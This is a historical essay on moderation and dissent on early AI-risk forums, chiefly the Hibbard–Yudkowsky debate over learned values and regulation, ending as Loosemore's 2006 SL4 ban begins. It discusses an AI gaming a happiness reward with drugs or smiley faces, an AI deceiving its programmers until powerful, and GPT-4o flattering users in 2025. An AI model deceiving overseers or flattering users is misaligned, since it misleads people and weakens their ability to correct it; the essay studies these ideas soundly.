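# Moderation, banning and dissent in early AI risk forums, and what became of the objections

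## The forums, who ran them and how they could silence someone

Governments, universities and large companies now argue about whether advanced artificial intelligence might endanger humanity, but from the 1990s until well into the 2010s, much of the detailed argument took place on a few email lists and blogs. The participants were programmers, philosophers, economists and students who often knew one another only through their messages. Several of these forums belonged to people with a stake in the answer, since a list's owner might also run, or be paid by, an organisation that existed to promote one view of the danger. Critics of that view have complained of bans, deletions and hostile voting. The people in charge have generally replied that they acted against bad conduct or poor reasoning, not against dissent. To judge these complaints, readers need to know who owned each forum, what the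 owner could do to a member, and what members had been told to expect.

### From the Extropians list to the Alignment Forum

The Extropians list belonged to the Extropy Institute, a Californian organisation of transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to go beyond the limits of human biology. The Institute's president, Max More (2000), wrote in *What is appropriate to the Extropians email list* that the list began in 1991. *A double feature on the extropians* describes the members as techno-optimist libertarians and names Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and Robin Hanson among the prominent ones. For a long time only Institute members and paying subscribers could join, and most of them knew each other. The Institute's director, Greg Burch (1998), recalled in *META: List Principles, Guidelines and Procedures* that it dropped the fee around 1995 and strangers joined.

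Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, wanted a narrower forum, so he founded SL4. The name is short for "Shock Level Four", the top level on his scale of how startling ideas about the future are. Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates its first message to 6 February 2000. That July, Yudkowsky and his backers incorporated the Singularity Institute, which took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Ben Goertzel, a researcher trying to build a general AI system, ran the AGI list (for "artificial general intelligence") from the early 2000s. Some people posted on both SL4 and the AGI list.

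Hanson, an economist, started Overcoming Bias in November 2006 as a group blog on errors of reasoning. An early snapshot lists 21 contributors, though the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, names Hanson and Yudkowsky as the primary authors. In February and March 2009 Yudkowsky moved his essays to a new site, LessWrong, where any registered reader with enough votes could post. The Singularity Institute hosted the site and recruited from it. In *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows*, Anna Salamon (2009) told LessWrong readers that fifteen of them had spent the previous summer in a house in Santa Clara under the Institute's auspices, and invited more to come. A subscriber forwarded the call to SL4.

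LessWrong later declined, and a new team rebuilt it and opened a public test version on 20 September 2017. In 2018 the same team launched the Alignment Forum, a site for technical research where only members could post.

### The dominant framing of the 2000s

Many of the critics disputed a single picture of the future, which the Singularity Institute held and which was common, though never universal, on SL4 and early LessWrong. In this view, once an AI can do AI research about as well as people can, it can improve its own design, and each improvement makes the next one easier. The takeoff, the passage from roughly human ability to something far beyond it, might then be very short. The machine would meanwhile pursue a fixed goal, which writers usually described as a utility function. This is a rule that gives every outcome a number, so that the machine chooses whatever it expects to score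 highest. If the rule leaves out something that people need, the machine has no reason to spare it, and if the machine has gained power quickly, nobody can correct the rule afterwards. The designers therefore have to specify the goal correctly before they switch the machine on. Yudkowsky called a superintelligent AI whose goals stay good for humans "Friendly AI", and the Institute was trying to find out how to build one.

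An opponent can reject one step and accept the others. Someone may agree that a badly specified goal would be fatal but think takeoff will last decades, or accept a fast takeoff but deny that a very intelligent machine would follow a crude rule to the letter. This matters when tracing what became of an objection, because a reply to one of these doubts does not answer the other.

Yudkowsky himself had come to the view at most a few years before critics encountered it on SL4. In March 1999, in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, he left it to others to consider whether a mature superintelligence would be sensitive to its starting conditions at all. He was concerned that an early, half-developed one might run amok. A month later he was recruiting people who wanted the singularity, the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, "as fast as possible".

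### What the owners forbade in writing

The Extropy Institute told new subscribers that some positions were unwelcome. David McFadzean (1996), who managed the list, sent round rules in *Re: Snipe Snipe Snipe* stating that it was not meant "as a forum for debating the basics". Anyone who argued for socialised medicine, or for dying a natural death at sixty, could expect members to refute the argument and then ignore it. The rules also barred fighting and insults. McFadzean acted as judge under what the Institute called a private legal code, and a separate adjudicator heard appeals. Members under attack were not to reply in public. It was itself an offence, punishable by removal, to post in defence of one's honour, to set the record straight, or to announce that one would no longer read somebody's messages.

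Burch's revision of August 1998 made the Institute's ownership explicit. The Institute could expel any subscriber at any time without notice. As a courtesy, it would first try to follow a procedure, but subscribers had no right to insist on it. The person complaining had to identify the offending message and certify an honest attempt to settle the matter privately, and the losing side could appeal to a panel of Institute members who held no office.

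In practice the Institute seldom acted. E. Shaun Russell, its operations officer, described the method in *List Rules Part 1* (2001) as hands-off except in extreme circumstances. His one example was a 1999 moratorium on arguing about guns. If he saw a problem, he passed it to More, who made the decision with Burch and the board.

In November 2000 More introduced an approval step for newcomers, as a stop-gap against people who joined to cause trouble. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: Extropians Mailing List --Approval Procedure*, predicted that it would kill the list. He asked instead for "moderators who are less reluctant to exercise the power that they have", and for somebody to check the first five messages from each new poster. In the same month More agreed with Yudkowsky that astrology and numerology had no place on the list, but called his general idea of a suitable topic "overly narrow".

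Yudkowsky had already tried a much stricter model. On a list he opened in April 1999, he approved each subscriber himself and excluded philosophy, ethics and the question of "whether a future is desirable in principle" (Yudkowsky, 1999, *LIST: Singularitarians*). He called such questions legitimate but sent them back to the Extropians. Members who could not spell, reason or keep to the topic would lose their places. He said openly that the standard was not meant to be fair. Because the movement had more brains than money, a millionaire with a passing interest could join on easier terms than a poor enthusiast.

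SL4 was more open than that, but it inherited the same temper. Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, called it a "topic focus" list as opposed to a "free speech" one. Its posted policy told members not to rehash the basics. Moderators might refer a writer to the archive or to another list if SL4 had already discussed the subject or if they thought posters should already know it. Newcomers were to read for a week before writing. The policy forbade one-line replies, attachments and the quoting of whole messages. It also asked for careful prose, because about 200 people read the list in September 2002 and a minute of the writer's time that saved each of them two seconds was well worth it. It warned anybody unsure whether humans had evolved or had come by flying saucer that "your first post will probably be your last". Under the heading "Sniper-based moderation", the policy quoted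 a member who had supposed that a moderator was a kind of sheepdog who gathered in strays, not a sniper who picked off the fringe, and added that a sniper was exactly what was intended. The companion chat page promised only that the chat room, unlike the mailing list, was sometimes friendly to beginners.

None of these clauses forbade criticism of the Singularity Institute or of Friendly AI, but they left a great deal to the moderator's judgement, including what counted as basic. An owner who believes he refuted an objection years ago will see its return as rehashing, while a critic who thinks the refutation failed will see the rule against repetition as a way to protect a conclusion. Both can be sincere, and the policy's wording doesn't settle which of them is right. The 2006 ban of Richard Loosemore, a critic of the dominant framing, was partly the result of such a dispute.

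When LessWrong opened, Yudkowsky prohibited discussion of the singularity and artificial general intelligence until the end of April 2009, as LessWrong's *topic that must not be named* records, and members began calling the Singularity Institute "The Institute that Must Not be Named". The stated purpose was to keep the new site focused on rationality, after AI had crowded that subject out on Overcoming Bias for some months. The rule applied equally to the Institute's supporters and critics and had an end date, so it is poor evidence of hostility to dissent, but it does show that an owner could ban a whole subject by announcement.

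### Lists, votes and gates

The mildest power was to order an end to a thread, which stopped one conversation but left everyone free to start another. A ban took away a person's right to post. Deletion removed a text but did not necessarily stop its author from posting. Gating came before any of these, because it restricted who could post at all. More's approval step was a gate, and so is the membership list of a research forum.

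How effective each of these was depended on the technology. A mailing list sends every accepted message to every subscriber at once. The owner can later remove a message from the web archive but not from subscribers' inboxes, so banning someone is much more effective than deleting their messages. Every bad message also wastes every reader's time, which explains why owners of busy lists were strict about form. Owners could still choose to be lenient. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had run a philosophical list called the everything-list since 1998, wrote in a LessWrong thread, *meta deletion policy*, that his list had no explicit moderation policy and that he blocked only spam and the occasional completely off-topic post.

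On a forum with voting, readers raise or lower a post's score. An unpopular comment sinks or is hidden behind a link, and its author's karma, the running total of votes they have received, can limit what they may do next. In February 2009, while the site was still in testing, Yudkowsky wrote that he was waiting to see what happened to "the tone of comments once threading and voting is enabled". A ban on SL4 was one person's decision, with a date and usually a stated reason that others could dispute. When forty anonymous readers vote a comment down, no one person has made the decision, and the author may never learn whether they disliked the argument, the manner or the writer.

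### Four fates of an objection

An objection raised on one of these forums could end in four ways. It was *excluded* if moderators removed its author or closed discussion of its subject, *answered* if somebody rebutted it, *absorbed* if it changed the programme it criticised, and *rediscovered* if other people later reached the same point without drawing on the first critic.

A dated ban, deletion or topic rule is enough to establish exclusion, whatever the moderator's motive. A reply counts as an answer if it denies a premise or inference that the critic relied on, even if the reply is wrong. Remarks about the critic's competence do not count. The labels can overlap. For example, a moderator may ban someone whose argument another member has already answered, and the same argument may resurface ten years later.

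Absorption and rediscovery are hard to tell apart, because in both cases an idea that a community once resisted appears in its later work. A citation, an acknowledgement or a recorded exchange between the critic and the later author, followed by a change of direction, suggests absorption. Without such evidence, rediscovery is the better guess, but it is only a guess, since people can forget where they read an argument. Both explanations also require the two ideas to be the same, and two writers who say that a machine should learn human values may have quite different methods in mind.

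### What survives of the record

This account depends on the archives, which are incomplete. *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1996) mentioned in July 1996 that the Extropians list had moved to a new server and that posts were now appearing in its archive. The list was then about five years old. A searchable edition, *an interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, holds 130,000 messages by some 2,000 authors across about eight years. The successor list brings the total to 256,000 messages, but about a year and a half is missing between the two. A member of both lists attributes the gap to technical trouble.

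SL4 faded out. In March 2011 a long-standing subscriber proposed to close it formally and got a mixed, muted response. He then compared its traffic with that of other sites and found LessWrong roughly a thousand times more active. When he unsubscribed some weeks later, he reported that only spam had followed his last message. *Online Community Aging* (2011) graphs monthly posts on SL4 and three other fading lists, and describes the same slow loss of active members. Competition from easier sites explains the decline better than bans do. The man who proposed closure thought the list had suffered from too little moderation and from endless repetition, which its policy forbade. Another member had begun commenting on Overcoming Bias because he doubted that readers would bother to subscribe to a list.

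The closure debate also prompted people to save the messages. One member copied the website, and Wei Dai wanted the raw mail files, which he had only from 2002 onwards. A web copy survives under his domain, but it is awkward to use. In *SL4 in more legible format* (2021), the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo offered to pay somebody for a readable version.

Private correspondence is mostly absent from the record, partly because of the forums' own rules. The Extropy Institute required members to try to settle quarrels off the list and forbade them to explain in public why they had stopped talking to someone. On the Singularitarian list, Yudkowsky treated every message as semi-confidential unless its author had marked it public. Deletions also left gaps in the record. After LessWrong's relaunch, a member protested in *New moderation tools and moderation guidelines* against deletions and bans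 that left no trace.

People who left quietly or never posted are even harder to count. One reader whose first language was not English later recalled on LessWrong that the expected standard of writing had put him off for about ten years, until machine translation improved. No moderator had acted against him, so he would not appear in any record of bans. The critics whose cases can be followed in detail argued at length in public and usually had somewhere else to publish when a forum closed to them.

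## Bill Hibbard's case for learned values and regulation, 2002 to 2006

Bill Hibbard worked on computer visualisation at the University of Wisconsin's Space Science and Engineering Center. From 2002 to 2006 he argued on SL4 and the AGI list that the Singularity Institute was wrong about how to make an AI safe and about who should be responsible for it. Nobody removed him from either list, and Yudkowsky answered him at length, often line by line, and eventually cited him in a book chapter as an example of how AI safety fails. His case is useful to compare with those of critics who lost the right to post, because a ban cannot explain what happened to his ideas.

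### Rewarding a machine for human happiness

Hibbard's proposal relied on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to do what earns reward. *Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001), a column in the journal *Computer Graphics*, described two steps. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learned to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. This step is supervised learning, in which a system generalises from examples that people have labelled. Engineers would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into much more capable machines as their innate values, so that human happiness served as reward and unhappiness as punishment.

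Hibbard preferred learned values to laws that machines must obey. In *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design* (2002), he argued that fixed rules would fail for the same reason that nobody can define a machine's behaviour with a list of hand-written instructions.

Yudkowsky and Hibbard set out their technical disagreement on SL4 in December 2002. Yudkowsky thought that a simple system running on reward and punishment would break down once it could rewrite itself. He argued that reinforcement changes a system's goals, and that a system judging everything by its present goals would treat such a change as a threat and delete the machinery that causes it. Hibbard answered that Yudkowsky was imagining a crude learner. Any serious learner, he said, has to solve the credit assignment problem of working out which earlier actions led to a later reward. This requires an internal simulation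 of the world, which a machine could also use to plan for people's long-term happiness instead of just seeking the next smile. Hibbard repeated this answer, with variations, for the next four years.

### The critique of May 2003

On 9 May 2003 Hibbard sent both lists a message titled *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (SIAI was the Institute's abbreviation). In it he criticized the Institute's guidelines and the long document they were based on, Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*.

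Hibbard's main complaint was political. The Institute expected any regulations that Congress enforced to be "completely unworkable", and trusted that the most advanced projects would attract the brightest researchers, who would be most likely to handle the problem well. Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, replied that corporations and governments, not researchers, would choose the machines' goals. Corporations would choose profit, and governments would choose political and military power. The dangerous machines would run on five-billion-dollar computers, not five-thousand-dollar desktops, and would form close personal relations with huge numbers of people. He argued that only a public movement could force the owners to protect everyone else, and that it would need an agency to monitor development and enforce the rules. His forecast of who would build the leading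 systems, and at what scale, has held up well.

The guidelines also depended on undefined terms, including "valid", "good", "mistaken" and "programmers' intentions". *Creating Friendly AI* proposed that the machine should regard its purpose as received from its makers, so that it would treat a typing error or a deluded programmer as an outside disturbance and correct for it. Hibbard pointed out that the Institute left the programmers or the AI itself to decide which influences were disturbances, and that a wealthy organisation could therefore define the terms to suit its own interests. The definition of friendliness had a similar gap, because it required an AI that knew most of humanity well enough to separate what all people share from what is peculiar to each. Only a superintelligence could do that, and until one existed, whoever was programming the machine would decide what it valued.

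Hibbard's remaining objection was to the Institute's model of intelligence as Bayesian reasoning, which means updating degrees of belief as evidence comes in. He thought such reasoning grows out of learning from sensation and reward, so a safety analysis that left out sensation and reward dealt with the wrong kind of machine.

Yudkowsky replied within hours. He conceded that the definitions were missing, called his theory "confessedly incomplete", and agreed that this was alarming. He conceded almost nothing on politics. He argued that anyone who knew how to give an AI chosen values could as easily give it values representative of the whole species, while anyone who did not know how would destroy the world whatever they intended. He said there was "nothing to fight over", because people struggling for control of the machine's values were only competing for the chance to commit suicide. He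 also said he could not write guidelines that would keep a project safe unless its researchers understood the subject deeply enough to have written the same guidelines themselves. On intelligence, he held that reinforcement learning follows from Bayesian reasoning and compared "non-Bayesian reasoning" to a perpetual motion machine.

He also listed six assumptions he thought Hibbard's politics required, including that no single AI would race ahead of the others, that AI morality was easy, and that government workers could inspect a design and tell whether it was safe. Hibbard replied on 11 May, denying that he held several of these. He said he had never called safe AI easy or proposed a non-Bayesian logic. He also noted that government workers already inspected nuclear plants, which nobody thought was simple either.

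In part of his reply, Yudkowsky denied premises that Hibbard's argument needed, which counts as an answer in the sense used here. He also found it hard to believe that anyone who truly mastered the art of building a moral mind would use it for something "small and mean". This part is weaker because it is a guess about the character of experts, and Hibbard had already observed that history gives little reason to trust individuals' good intentions.

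### One enforceable rule

Ben Goertzel, who ran the AGI list, suggested that the two men were disagreeing about takeoff, since governments would have time for inspection and review only if AI improved gradually. Hibbard largely accepted this in a message of 26 May. He expected years or decades to pass between the first intelligent machines and the singularity, partly because judgement has to be learned from experience, and he thought frightened voters would demand action during that time. He saw three possible policies: prohibiting AI, leaving it alone, or regulating it. He thought prohibition technically impossible, attributed the hands-off policy to the Institute and most of SL4, and called regulation the best of three bad options.

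Yudkowsky then gave Hibbard a challenge that he said no advocate of regulation had yet met: "Name one specific regulation, in enough detail to make it enforceable". Hibbard sent a draft on 29 May, warning that he had no experience of law or policing. The draft required any artifact that learned and could perform at least N mathematical operations per second to have human happiness as its only initial reinforcement value. He guessed that N might be 10^15, a figure high enough to exempt ordinary applications and low enough to cover anything much cleverer than a person.

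Most of the message dealt with enforcement. In the strict version, only a government project modelled on the Manhattan Project would be allowed to build machines above the threshold. In the looser version, private projects could obtain licences, but inspectors would be embedded in their design teams and the designers would bear the burden of proof. Because computer chips are everywhere but only a few factories make them, regulators could require manufacturers to build in a mechanism that shut powerful chips down if someone clustered them without a certificate. Treaties would set up international bodies like the International Atomic Energy Agency. He also listed ways these controls might fail, including a scenario involving Saddam Hussein, a million PlayStation 2 consoles and a remote province of Kazakhstan.

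Yudkowsky objected to the rule itself, not to the policing. He replied that a machine told to produce happy faces and voices could meet that goal with a euphoric drug, or with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins", and would behave well only until it had the power to replace people. Hibbard responded on 30 May that an intelligent mind would build a model connecting happiness with family, freedom, work and friends, much as a baby's liking for warmth and milk grows into love for its mother. He wrote that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice pleased him but had never made him think of drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

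The exchange then soured. Yudkowsky said that Congress did not understand how little it knew, and that if he were a regulator he would prohibit Hibbard's own design. Hibbard replied that prohibiting reinforcement learning "would ensure safety by eliminating intelligence". On his website he accused the Institute of contempt for the democratic process and the general public, and compared it to the Marxists he had argued with in his youth. Yudkowsky's stated position was narrower. He held that democracy has known defects and that they would be fatal in this case.

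### Smiley faces and two datasets

In June 2006, three years after the mannequin example, Yudkowsky circulated a similar argument in a draft chapter on AI for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection that Oxford University Press published in 2008. He quoted Hibbard's 2001 proposal and followed it with an old story about the US Army. Researchers train a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs, and it performs perfectly until the army tries it on new pictures. The photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days, so the network has learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky never traced the story to a source and said it might be apocryphal. He then asked whether an AI built to Hibbard's plan would tile the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces.

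Hibbard objected on 5 June that he had never proposed the army's kind of network, and that any machine clever enough to be dangerous would recognise people better than people do. In his public *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he argued more bluntly that the scenario contradicted itself by requiring an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human being. He thought this showed Yudkowsky's "preference for drama over reason".

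Yudkowsky's message of 12 June contains his fullest answer. Telling two pictures apart, he wrote, is trivial, because their pixels differ and a computer need only compare them. Sorting pictures into the groups that a person had in mind is another matter, since nothing in the pixels records what the person wanted. He illustrated this with two sets of data. The training set has three human smiles, labelled as positive examples, and twelve negative ones: dogs, cats, boats and a car. Later, when the AI has become superintelligent, it meets eighteen new items, including things that were nowhere in its training. Two simple rules show the difficulty:

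| Items | Rule A: a human smile | Rule B: anything shaped like a smile |
|---|---|---|
| Training: 3 human smiles | Yes | Yes |
| Training: 12 animals and vehicles | No | No |
| New: 2 human smiles | Yes | Yes |
| New: 3 molecular smiley faces | No | **Yes** |
| New: 13 animals, boats, galaxies and nanofactories | No | No |

Both rules get all fifteen training examples right, so testing the machine on those examples can't show which rule it learned. The rules disagree only about smiley faces, and the training set had none. A machine that learned Rule B can tell a smiley face from a person, but its rule ignores the difference because no training label separated the two. More intelligence makes the machine better at applying its rule but gives it no reason to switch to the other one.

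Two years later, Yudkowsky quantified this in *Magical Categories* (2008), an essay published on the blog Overcoming Bias. A 256-by-256 black-and-white picture has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible pictures. If a concept is any way of sorting all of those into yes and no, there are 2^(2^65,536) concepts. Each labelled picture eliminates half of the remaining concepts, those that would have given it the opposite label. But the concepts that survive are still evenly split between yes and no on every unlabelled picture, so the examples alone never determine how to classify a new one. That depends on the learner's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to prefer some rules to others.

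This argument proves only that a learner must have a bias. Whether a machine's bias will differ disastrously from ours depends on how people build and train the machine.

Hibbard wrote on 15 June that people agree on most classifications and could not understand one another otherwise. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to classify things as people do if it were rewarded for agreeing with them. He said there is "pretty unanimous consensus" that a molecular smiley face is not a human. He accepted one correction from Yudkowsky, that he should speak of classifying things as humans do instead of recognising them accurately.

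Yudkowsky had anticipated this answer too. The machine must also learn the category "agreement from humans" from examples, and tiny loudspeakers voicing approval might satisfy it. Hibbard wanted people to keep correcting the machine, but Yudkowsky had argued on 6 June that correction works only while the machine is weak. A young AI can't tile anything with smiley faces, so it never learns that it shouldn't. Once it can, its makers' frowns count for little against a vast number of smiling molecules. Much therefore depends again on the speed of takeoff. If machines gain power slowly, people can label the strange cases as they turn up. Hibbard also replied that a machine with such a gap in its understanding would not be intelligent enough to threaten anyone, and Richard Loosemore made a similar claim on SL4.

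### Which paper to quote

Hibbard and Yudkowsky also quarrelled about whether Yudkowsky was quoting Hibbard fairly. By 2004 Hibbard had dropped the hard-wiring. His newer design had two sets of processes. The first kept learning to recognise people and their happiness, and was rewarded when people agreed with it. The second learned how to act, and was rewarded by happiness as the first set currently recognised it. On 7 June 2006 Hibbard repudiated the passage Yudkowsky was quoting and asked him to use the 2004 paper instead.

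Yudkowsky refused. He said that no paragraph in the later paper would introduce the idea to an outsider as clearly, and that he saw no difference between the versions that affected his criticism. He also explained why he had chosen to criticize Hibbard. The book's editors wanted authors to quote named opponents, and he thought it unfair to hold people to emails they had written in half an hour, so he had searched for a journal article. This excluded critics who had only posted to mailing lists. The article he found was a magazine-style column, although he described it as peer-reviewed.

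Yudkowsky did offer to add a footnote linking to Hibbard's rebuttal and mentioning the 2004 design. Hibbard accepted with thanks but remained unhappy about the example. The finished chapter, which Yudkowsky (2007) also posted on his own site, includes the footnote and an acknowledgement of Hibbard as a reader. Few critics in this history had their reply linked to by the person they were criticising. Hibbard also mentioned that his recent posts to a third list, extropy-chat, had all bounced "for some reason", and he asked someone to forward his message. Nothing indicates that a moderator was responsible.

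### What became of learned values

*Magical Categories* gave Yudkowsky's side of the argument a much larger audience and a harsher tone. In it, he reprinted Hibbard's complaint to dissect it, and remarked in passing that most people who wanted to build such machines were "utterly unsuited to the task". He argued that Hibbard underestimated how many human values go into a word like "smile", because Hibbard judged the picture without noticing he was doing so and took the result for a property of the picture. Yudkowsky concluded that nobody would solve the problem without stepping outside "induction on human-labeled training data" altogether.

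The readers' reactions were mixed. One said the belittling tone was bad for debate. Another thought the smiley faces were a stupid illustration of a sound point and suggested a drug in the water supply instead. A third pointed out that an AI wanting smiles would get very few by pleasing its programmers, so it would have a strong motive to deceive them until it was powerful. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, agreed that rewarding happy faces was too shallow a goal, but he doubted that a superintelligence could confuse faces with happy people by accident, and said he would need to read more of Hibbard. People were still linking to the essay in 2023. The highest-scoring LessWrong post that links to it, with 364 points, is a list of objections to Yudkowsky's views from that year.

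In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) admitted that an AI rewarded for people's satisfaction would alter people to make them easier to satisfy. He credited the general point to Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey, and still maintained that the smiley-face argument was wrong, though now moot. His admission is nevertheless close to the other half of Yudkowsky's 2003 objection, about the euphoric drug.

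Hibbard set out his repair in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, a paper for the AGI-12 conference at Oxford in December 2012. It divides the work between two agents. The first only observes and learns, while simpler machines talk to people on its behalf. From a record h of everything observed so far, it picks the program q that maximises P(h | q) × 4^(−|q|), where |q| is the program's length in bits. This program is the explanation of the record that best combines accuracy with brevity, and it includes a model of each person's values. The second agent acts in the world. It uses the model of each person to score a possible future between 0 and 1, then averages the scores after applying a curve that gives extra weight to raising the lowest ones. The scores are based on people's values as they stood at the start, so the agent gains nothing by changing what people want later.

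The Singularity Institute gave this paper its Turing Prize for the best safety paper at the conference, as Hobson reported for Hibbard's own department in *Bill Hibbard Awarded Turing Prize* (2012). Six years earlier, a co-founder of the Institute had used Hibbard as a warning. Before the award, the Institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, had invited Hibbard to a published discussion, the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012). Muehlhauser was unsure how far they disagreed about machines learning human values, since the Institute's own favoured scheme also had an AI learn them. But he insisted that being able to learn human values is different from being motivated to serve them, and that nobody could build a Friendly AI from a reinforcement learner. Hibbard compared learning human values to machine translation, where programs that learned from large samples of real language had beaten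 rules written by linguists.

The Institute did not get the idea of learned values from Hibbard. Yudkowsky was already writing in 2004 about machines that would work out what people want. Hibbard's views changed more clearly than the Institute's, as he gave up hard-wired values and then the reward for satisfaction.

The method that AI companies adopted came from a 2017 paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind. People watched pairs of short clips of a machine's behaviour and chose the better one. A reward model learned to predict their choices, and the machine learned to do what the reward model scored highly, while people kept supplying new comparisons. Companies later trained chatbots in this way. The method has the same two layers as Hibbard's 2004 design, with approval in place of happiness. Legg, a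 co-author, had come across Hibbard's idea nine years earlier, but that is thin evidence of influence, and the paper places itself in a line of research on learning from human ratings and rankings. Rediscovery is the better guess, both here and in a similar case. Hibbard (2019), writing on Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*, found its principles very close to those of his own prize paper and took this as vindication, while conceding that his paper had been "largely forgotten".

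Training on human feedback has supported part of each side's case. It made language models far more useful and better behaved by induction on human judgements, the approach that *Magical Categories* said would have to be abandoned. It also produced a mild version of the failure that Yudkowsky described. In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its model GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses, and withdrew it within days. In May the company blamed a combination of changes, including an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it said had weakened the main reward signal that kept flattery in check. Flattery earns approval, and users' approval was part of what earned reward, so the behaviour can be explained without supposing that the model mistook flattery for help. The company could also see the fault and reverse it, as Hibbard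 expected with machines that don't yet outmatch their makers.

### What became of regulation

In the 2012 dialogue, Hibbard asked the Institute to address the political risk of a small group using AI to dominate everyone else. Muehlhauser called the political problem very hard and doubted that the public could decide such matters wisely. He suggested having governments treat machine superintelligence as a weapon of mass destruction, but feared this might start an arms race.

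The organisation's policy changed about a decade later. In January 2024 the Institute, by then called MIRI, announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for an international ban on building superintelligence. That November MIRI's governance researchers drafted an agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would limit the computation used in training, track AI chips and verify how their owners use them.

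Hibbard's message of May 2003 contains much of this machinery: the threshold, the control of chips, the inspectors and the treaty. But he thought a prohibition impossible, and wanted governments to make sure that powerful AIs had the right values. MIRI wants a prohibition because it still believes what Yudkowsky told Hibbard, that nobody can write rules that make such a project safe. Hibbard had described three possible policies: leaving AI alone, regulating it and forbidding it. MIRI went straight from the first to the third. Its stated reason was that technical research was very unlikely to succeed in time, which does not draw on Hibbard's argument about corporate and state power. So although the 2012 dialogue shows that MIRI's leadership had heard him out, this too looks like rediscovery.

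Legislators have come closer to his middle course. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to a dedicated AI Office, although LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* warns that the scope of the duty is legally uncertain. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Both laws decide which models to cover by the total computation used in training, whereas Hibbard used computing speed. A machine running at his limit of 10^15 operations per second would need more than three hundred years to reach the European threshold of 10^25 operations. A single leading AI chip now runs at about Hibbard's limit, so his rule would today cover almost every serious AI laboratory and many small ones.

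Neither law specifies what an AI should value, as the core of his draft did. Both resemble his later, more modest demand that developers be open about how their systems work and what they use them for. He proposed transparency in a submission to the White House in October 2016, and in 2019 he was still complaining that voluntary ethics principles served to keep mandatory standards away. Legal analysts have also examined his stricter option, a government monopoly on the most dangerous work. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) identifies the Atomic Energy Act as an American precedent for classifying AI research, and warns that classification would be a "classic prior restraint" on speech.

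## The banning of Richard Loosemore from SL4 in 2006

Bill Hibbard remained on SL4 throughout the summer of 2006, but Yudkowsky banned Richard Loosemore at the end of August and told the other members to stop discussing him. Loosemore, who described himself as a cognitive scientist and AI researcher, thought the Singularity Institute was wrong about what would motivate an intelligent machine. He and Yudkowsky had been arguing about a psychology experiment, but Loosemore has always maintained that this was not the real reason for the ban.

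### The Linda experiment

The experiment concerns the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. Yudkowsky posted to SL4 an extract from his chapter on errors of judgement for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection that also contains his chapter on AI. Members were discussing how far anyone could criticise the forecasts of futurists such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and a forecast that combines many uncertain claims is an obvious place to look for this mistake.

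The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had given their subjects a description of a woman called Linda. She was 31, single, outspoken and very bright, had studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and social justice, and had joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They then asked which was more probable: that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Of 142 undergraduates at the University of British Columbia, 85% chose the feminist bank teller. Taken literally, that answer must be wrong, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller, or in symbols, p(A & B) ≤ p(A). Tversky and Kahneman argued that people judge by representativeness, or how well the description fits, and Linda sounds much more like a feminist than like a bank teller.

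In *The Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy* (3 May 2006), Loosemore proposed that the students had answered a different question. People constantly fill in what a speaker leaves out, a skill studied in pragmatics. If someone offers a choice between "a bank teller and a feminist" and "a bank teller", an ordinary listener may take the shorter option to mean a bank teller who is *not* a feminist. Suppose that among a thousand women like Linda there are twenty bank tellers, fifteen of them feminists. Read literally, "a bank teller" covers all twenty, so the students were wrong to rate it less likely than the option that covers fifteen. On Loosemore's reading it covers only the five who are not feminists, and the students were right. He thought that anyone who wanted the literal answer would normally have added that Linda might or might not be a feminist.

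Yudkowsky's extract also described an experiment that this reading could not explain. One group of students estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America in 1983 that drowned more than a thousand people. Another group estimated the chance of a Californian earthquake causing such a flood, and gave a higher figure. Neither group saw the other's question, so the students could not have compared the two wordings. Loosemore suggested that the first group had thought only of ordinary floods, which seldom kill so many, while the second had taken the link between earthquake and flood as given and had estimated the chance of a deadly earthquake. This explanation is plausible, but it still means that the first group's estimate was too low, because it left out floods caused by earthquakes.

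Loosemore offered his account only as an "existence proof" that another explanation was possible. He said it would have to be tested, and that somebody might already have done so. He also agreed that forecasters who multiplied probabilities badly deserved the criticism. But he said that many forecasts only list trends that point the same way, or offer several partly independent arguments, and that the conjunction rule does not refute those.

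He ended his message with a more pointed question about AI researchers who believed that thought should consist of calculating probabilities and that human minds did this badly. He asked whether they would even notice evidence that human thinking was more powerful than such calculation. He doubted it, because "cognitive dissonance trumps rationality". He named nobody, but Yudkowsky had been telling Hibbard since 2003 that Bayesian reasoning underlay intelligence.

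### From the reply to the ban

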